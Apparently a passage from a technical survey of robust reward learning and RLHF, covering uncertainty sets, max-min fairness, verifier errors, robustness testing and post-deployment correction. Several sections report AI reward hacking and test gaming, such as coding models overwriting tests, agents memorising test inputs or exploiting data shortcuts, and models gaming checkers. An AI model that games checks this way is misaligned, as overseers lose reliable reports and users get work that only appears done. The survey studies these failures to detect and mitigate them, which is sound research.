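*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the adversary change the mix of prompts by moving a fixed share of the probability to those with the highest loss. This protects a model whose users ask different questions from those in training, but it does not change the utility of each answer.

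*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead treats the preferences as uncertain. It argues that developers control how they collect prompts and answers and can resolve doubts about them with more data, but human preferences will stay noisy no matter how many comparisons people make.

A simple version shows how doubt about preferences changes training. Let m be the DPO margin, β times the log of how much the policy has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows, so DPO always gains by pushing the two answers further apart. If the label is wrong, the loss is −log σ(−m), which equals −log σ(m) + m. An adversary who can reverse the label with probability up to ρ therefore adds ρm to the loss when m is positive. The total is lowest at

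m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ),

which is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. Training now has a reason to stop.

The same calculation shows how large the set must be to cover a bias that annotators share. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a flattering answer, but only 40% of people would prefer it after reflection. To include the 40% figure, the set must let the adversary move the preference by 30 points. The range then also includes an even split, so the robust loss is lowest at m = 0. Training on this comparison would leave the odds between the two answers as they were in the reference policy.

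*TPO* (2026) uses an adversary that can change the preferences, the prompts and the weights of different groups in the data. The part that changes preferences reduces to a penalty on positive margins, which stops them from growing without limit. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) covers the case where the policy being trained writes the answers that people compare, and bounds the error in each comparison separately.

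### Groups that want different things

The set of rewards can also describe real disagreement between people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward model for each group of people and maximises the average reward of the worst-off group. It proves that a single reward model can't align a policy with sufficiently diverse preferences, and tests its own method on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

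The formula is the same as before, but here every reward in the set is correct for some group. More data about each group would not shrink the set to one reward, and the max-min rule becomes a judgement about fairness between groups. The rule also requires the groups' rewards to be on comparable scales. *MPO* (2025) relates this approach to the more common method of training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. In effect, the max-min rule chooses the weights least favourable to the policy.

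### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Another approach is to find answers that fool the reward model and retrain it on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a second language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores differently. If the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers, the researchers retrain the reward model with that answer as an example of a bad one.

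This adversary can find mistakes that nobody listed in advance, whereas a fixed ensemble can penalise them only when they happen to come up. But the adversary searches for disagreement between the reward models, so nothing steers it towards errors that both models share.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models with a combination of several forms of adversarial training, then used them to train Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies stayed closer to the reference policy than those trained on the original reward models, and an AI judge preferred their answers by a statistically significant margin. The strongest adversarial training produced policies about as good as those from medium-strength training.

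### Robust training with checkable rewards

Rewards that a program can check also have errors, as shown by the coding models that overwrote their tests. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of the effect of such errors. On one account, reinforcement learning withstands error rates of up to 20%, and any reward hacking comes from the model's earlier training. On the other, reinforcement learning amplifies even rare hacking, and systematic errors can delay progress or make performance collapse.

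The kind of error may explain part of the difference. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time. A policy that is correct with probability p then has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.6p, so better policies still score higher, though the errors weaken the signal. If a checker instead always accepts one type of wrong answer, a policy can earn full reward by giving only that type. The reasoning models in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, did this by listing a label for each example, while models trained without checkable rewards did not.

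One remedy is to let the checker adapt. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests that expose faulty programs. The model first learns to write tests that a reference solution passes, then tests that the current faulty programs fail. Requiring the reference solution to pass limits the test writer much as an uncertainty set limits an adversary. Without this requirement, the model could earn reward by writing tests that no correct program passes.

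Another remedy is to combine a program's check with a learned reward model or an AI judge that checks whether the answer does what the user meant. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that did this. The extra model makes training more expensive and has errors of its own.

The choice between the mean and the minimum comes up again when AI judges score answers against a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted average lets easy criteria make up for failing a critical one. With five equally weighted criteria, a medical answer that recommends a dangerous dose could still score 0.8. The paper instead groups criteria that must all hold, and an answer earns a group's reward only if it meets all of them. The score is then the average of each group's minimum.

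Judges can also disagree about each criterion. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with scores from five AI judges. Averaging the scores equally did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving answers with high disagreement out of the training update did better than any judge used alone on a medical and a science benchmark. Leaving an answer out pushes the policy neither towards it nor away from it, so this is milder than scoring the answer by its harshest judge.

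Shared errors are also hard to handle here. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that it can be impossible to tell which accepted answers are correct, even from a complete record of training with a checker. It proposes auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the training update. The paper proves that this reduces reward hacking and improves correctness under certain conditions, and confirms the effect in small simulated problems where each answer is a single decision.

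## Testing whether the policy is robust

A worst-case guarantee depends on the uncertainty set, the adversary and how well training worked, so a designer should test the finished policy before relying on it. The natural comparison is an ordinary policy trained on the training utility alone, with the same number of training steps, random seeds and tuning runs. Otherwise, the effect of longer training could look like robustness. The comparison should also include the reference policy, because it sometimes has a better worst case than any policy that training produces.

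### Four measurements

The policies and transition probabilities stay fixed during the test, so changing the utility doesn't change what a policy does. The tester can record one large batch of trajectories for each policy and rescore it under any number of utilities. For a general utility, the tester should pool the trajectories before scoring them. Suppose a mixture of policies in the three-state example picks one side at the start of each run and keeps to it. Each run has an entropy of 0.69, but the pooled runs have an entropy of 1.02, which is the correct value for the mixture.

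The tester then scores each policy under four kinds of utility:

1. The training utility. The difference between the ordinary and robust policies is the price of robustness, the score given up for a better guarantee.
2. Plausible utilities that neither training nor tuning has used. They might come from a posterior, from a different group's comparisons or from a second designer.
3. The worst utility in the set.
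4. Utilities just outside the set, for example with a slightly larger radius or an extra feature.

An earlier example had two actions with training rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around those rewards. The ordinary policy always takes the action with the higher training reward, and the robust policy takes it with probability 4/7. The table uses held-out utilities sampled uniformly from the whole ball.

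| Measurement | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training utility | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Held-out utilities, average | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Held-out utilities, score exceeded 95% of the time | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Worst utility in the set | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Worst utility at a radius of 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The ordinary policy does better than the robust policy on average and on about three in five of the held-out utilities. A tester who reported only averages would conclude that robust training had failed, even though it achieved the designer's goal.

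*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses a similar procedure. The researchers trained every policy on the proxy alone and varied the correlation between the proxy and the true reward only in testing, drawing 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, max-min training had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features did best at certain correlations, such as about 0.3 in traffic.

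The tester should also check that the test utilities distinguish good behaviour from bad. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) did this before training any agent. The researchers wrote one policy that hides dirt by standing on it and another that takes dirt to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, the hiding policy scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0 on the true reward, while the bin policy scored 23.9 and 3.6. Test utilities that scored these policies equally would not help detect the fault.

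Another option is to deliberately build a misleading utility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) picked a policy with a low true return and added a bonus to the three transitions it used most. The best policies for three proxies built this way ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true return.

### What a random sample can establish

Suppose the tester draws 59 utilities independently from a distribution and the policy reaches its minimum acceptable score under all of them. If the policy failed on 5% or more of the distribution, the probability of seeing no failure would be at most

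0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048.

If the policy does not fail in 59 independent draws from the test distribution, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate under that distribution is below 5%. Fifty-eight draws are not quite enough, because a policy with a 5% failure rate would pass all of them with probability 0.051. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws without a failure. If one draw fails, the 5% claim requires 93 draws in total instead of 59.

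The calculation assumes that the tester chose the sample size in advance and did not use the draws to select the policy. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies, each on its own 59 utilities, and every policy has a failure rate of exactly 5%. The chance that at least one passes is 63%, so a pass is weak evidence of robustness if the designer reports only a policy that passed. The designer needs to test that policy again on a new sample.

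This calculation applies only to utilities inside the distribution. If every draw is a weighted sum of revenue and engagement quality, a million draws without a failure give no information about community well-being. A random sample can also miss the worst utility inside the distribution. A group of utilities that makes up 1% of the distribution has only a 45% chance of appearing in 59 draws.

### Using a fresh adversary

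The tester usually has to search for the worst case, but for expected rewards and a convex set of reward functions, they can often calculate the worst reward exactly from the policy's occupancy measure. When a search is needed, it should use a different adversary from the one used in training. The policy has already adapted to the training adversary, so a search with the same starting points and algorithm is likely to miss the same utilities that training missed.

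In the earlier imitation example, an adversary that started at ξ = 0.8 missed the worst case but would have found it by starting again from 0.2. Each new search changes only the utility and doesn't retrain the policy, so a tester can try thousands of starting points. Measuring worst-case regret takes more work because the tester also needs the best policy for each utility.

Experiments with Go show that a policy trained to resist one adversary can still lose to a newly trained one, although there the adversary is an opponent and not a utility. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, gradually became immune to one attack after training against it. After further training against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of 400 games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*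 Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

The adversary's settings also need tuning for each policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studied adversaries that alter what an agent observes. The settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent were often ineffective against another, so an agent tested against only a few attackers could look more robust than it was. The study used 2,328 trained attackers per agent, compared with the usual 30 to 200.

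Even a strong search gives only the lowest score found so far. The true worst-case value may be lower, so the tester should report how many searches ran and whether the last ones were still finding utilities under which the policy scored lower.

### Why the worst of many estimates is biased

Each score comes from a limited number of trajectories, so it is noisy, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be one that came out low by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the opposite case, where a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate and is then disappointed. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly 0, whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so by symmetry the lowest averages −0.85.

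The bias in the lowest score grows with the number of utilities tested. If a policy were equally good under 1,000 utilities and the errors were independent, its lowest score would average about 3.2 standard errors below the true value. Rescoring the same trajectories under each utility makes the errors correlated, which usually reduces the bias but does not remove it. Comparing one policy's lowest score over 1,000 utilities with another's over 50 would therefore be unfair to the first.

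To check how much noise affects the result, the tester can split the trajectories into two batches. The tester uses the first batch to find the utility under which the policy scores lowest, then uses the second to score the policy again under that utility. On average, the first score is no higher than the policy's true lowest score among the utilities tested, and the second is no lower. Noise is not a serious problem if the two scores are close, but the tester needs more trajectories if they are far apart.

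*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found a similar problem in image classification, where accuracy on the worst group tends to fall as the number of groups grows. Part of that fall is real, because a larger set of groups is more likely to include a hard one. The paper suggests averaging accuracy over the three worst groups, and choosing models by this average almost always gave fairer results in its most diverse setting. This kind of average is useful for comparing policies, but it can hide a disastrous result on a single utility, so a guarantee still needs the worst-case value.

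### How robust training goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The set omits the real deployment utility | The policy does well throughout the set but badly on an added feature or in the judgement of people who did not build the set | Add what is missing and train again |
| The set is so large that all policies tie | The robust, ordinary and random policies have nearly the same worst-case value | Shrink the set, or measure regret |
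| The adversary is weak | A fresh adversary finds a much lower score than the training adversary did | Strengthen the training adversary |
| The designer takes convergence for robustness | The results include flat loss curves and small gradients but no scores under changed utilities | Make the four measurements |
| Nobody reports the price of robustness | The results have no ordinary policy with an equal budget, or no scores under the training utility | Train one and report both scores |

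Several of these problems can occur together. In Liu and colleagues' exploration experiment, the training curves settled even though every policy had the same worst case. Scoring a random policy against the worst matrix would have revealed this.

Training records can reveal a weak adversary early. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tracked how often the adversary chose mazes in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. In the keys-and-chests task, where training with estimated regret failed, the adversary did not favour those mazes. The paper also tested policies on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Mapping the results showed which positions a policy had learned to handle, which an average score would not show. A tester could do the same with utilities by changing one feature weight at a time and plotting the score.

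### Benchmarks with hidden or changed objectives

General benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning mostly change something other than the objective. For example, one test in *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the reward. If the noise averages to zero, it doesn't change any policy's expected reward, so the test measures how well training works with noisy feedback.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones under 220 changes to observations, physics and other conditions. The robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest. Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of change they were designed for. Both results are reasons to measure robustness to a changed utility directly, even when a method is meant to provide it.

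Benchmarks for reward hacking come closer, because they separate the score an agent can see from the one that counts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test uses both in one query. The written specification requires everything the hidden tests check, and a reference program passes both sets.

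Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may come from agents that tried to build the full system and failed. This could partly explain why weaker models had larger gaps.

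*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in the data. In one of its three prediction tasks, many rows come from the same source, such as one user, and the public test contains sources that also appear in the training data. An agent can score well on the public test by looking up a source's past values, but this doesn't work on the hidden test, which contains only new sources. AI judges classified 57.1% of all runs by seven agents as reward hacking, and 82.5% of runs on this task. A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

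Hidden tests can also miss shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) found three cases in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the general problem, because the hidden cases were too similar to the visible ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in text games and automatically checks whether an agent uses them, so it doesn't rely on a second score. The check reliably detects use of the planted exploits, but an agent may find others.

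For language models, a second reward model often serves as the hidden utility. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used one that was not involved in policy updates. Under two standard training methods, the proxy and held-out scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the paper's regret-based method reached the highest held-out score. But the results table reports each method at the point where its held-out score was highest, which means using the test utility to decide when to stop. A designer who does this needs a third model for the final score.

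A held-out reward model can also make the same mistake as the first. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit them. On average, the models scored the good answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. When the exploit was to remove expressions of doubt, one model scored the good answer higher only 21.4% of the time. People should therefore check a sample of the answers that the held-out model scores highly.

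### Learning the utility after training

The main alternative to guarding in advance against a different deployment utility is to learn more about that utility later, by asking people, monitoring the policy and retraining it. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should keep learning after deployment wherever they can still get feedback on their performance, partly because goals change in ways that nobody foresaw during training.

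Options A (10 under u1 and 0 under u2) and C (4 under both) from the opening section show what each approach can gain. Suppose the policy chooses between them 100 times, and the designer learns which utility is right after the first ten choices.

| Plan | Total if u1 is right | Total if u2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always C | 400 | 400 |
| A first, then C if u2 is right | 1,000 | 360 |
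| C first, then A if u1 is right | 940 | 400 |

Starting with A and correcting later gains 600 points if u1 is right, and its worst case is only 40 points below that of always choosing C. Starting with C has the same worst case as always choosing C and still gains 540 points if u1 is right. However, starting with C works only if the designer can learn which utility is right while using C, for example by showing people simulated results of both options.

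If A lost 1,000 points per use under u2 and u2 were right, starting with A would give a total of −9,640, because the correction comes after ten bad outcomes. Starting with C would still give 400. It is therefore better to rely on correction when mistakes are minor, visible and reversible, but to guard in advance when a few uses could do lasting harm.

Asking before deployment avoids this risk, and the answers to the regret-based questions described earlier can be enough to choose a policy without determining every reward. But some preferences emerge only in use. *AdaptArena* (2026) tests whether web agents can infer them. Each of its 480 deployment tasks leaves out a preference that the agent must infer from the user's history. Reviewers checked that each task was ambiguous until the history was taken into account.

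Monitoring can be too slow to catch rare failures. If a policy does something harmful once in 100,000 uses, it takes about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of the harm occurring at least once, and the monitor must then recognise it. Feedback can also share the training utility's bias, for example when users who like flattery rate flattering answers highly. The policy may also change the preferences it is learning from, as in *Position*'s example of a recommendation system whose repeated suggestions alter what users want.

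A designer who plans to rely on later feedback should test the correction process with imperfect feedback. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) ran three tests of this kind on personal agents: reversing 20% of the feedback, withholding half of it, and replacing every user's preferences partway through. When the researchers reversed feedback, they still scored the agents against the true preferences, so an agent could not score well by following the wrong feedback.

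Retraining also takes time, especially when the designer doesn't know what changed. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) studies a learner that knows when a new deployment begins but not which rewards or transition probabilities have changed. If only a few have, most of the old data is still valid, but it is hard to work out which part to discard. Until the new policy is ready, people have to keep using the old one, switch to a safer one or stop. The new policy then has to be tested too, on utilities that weren't used in retraining.
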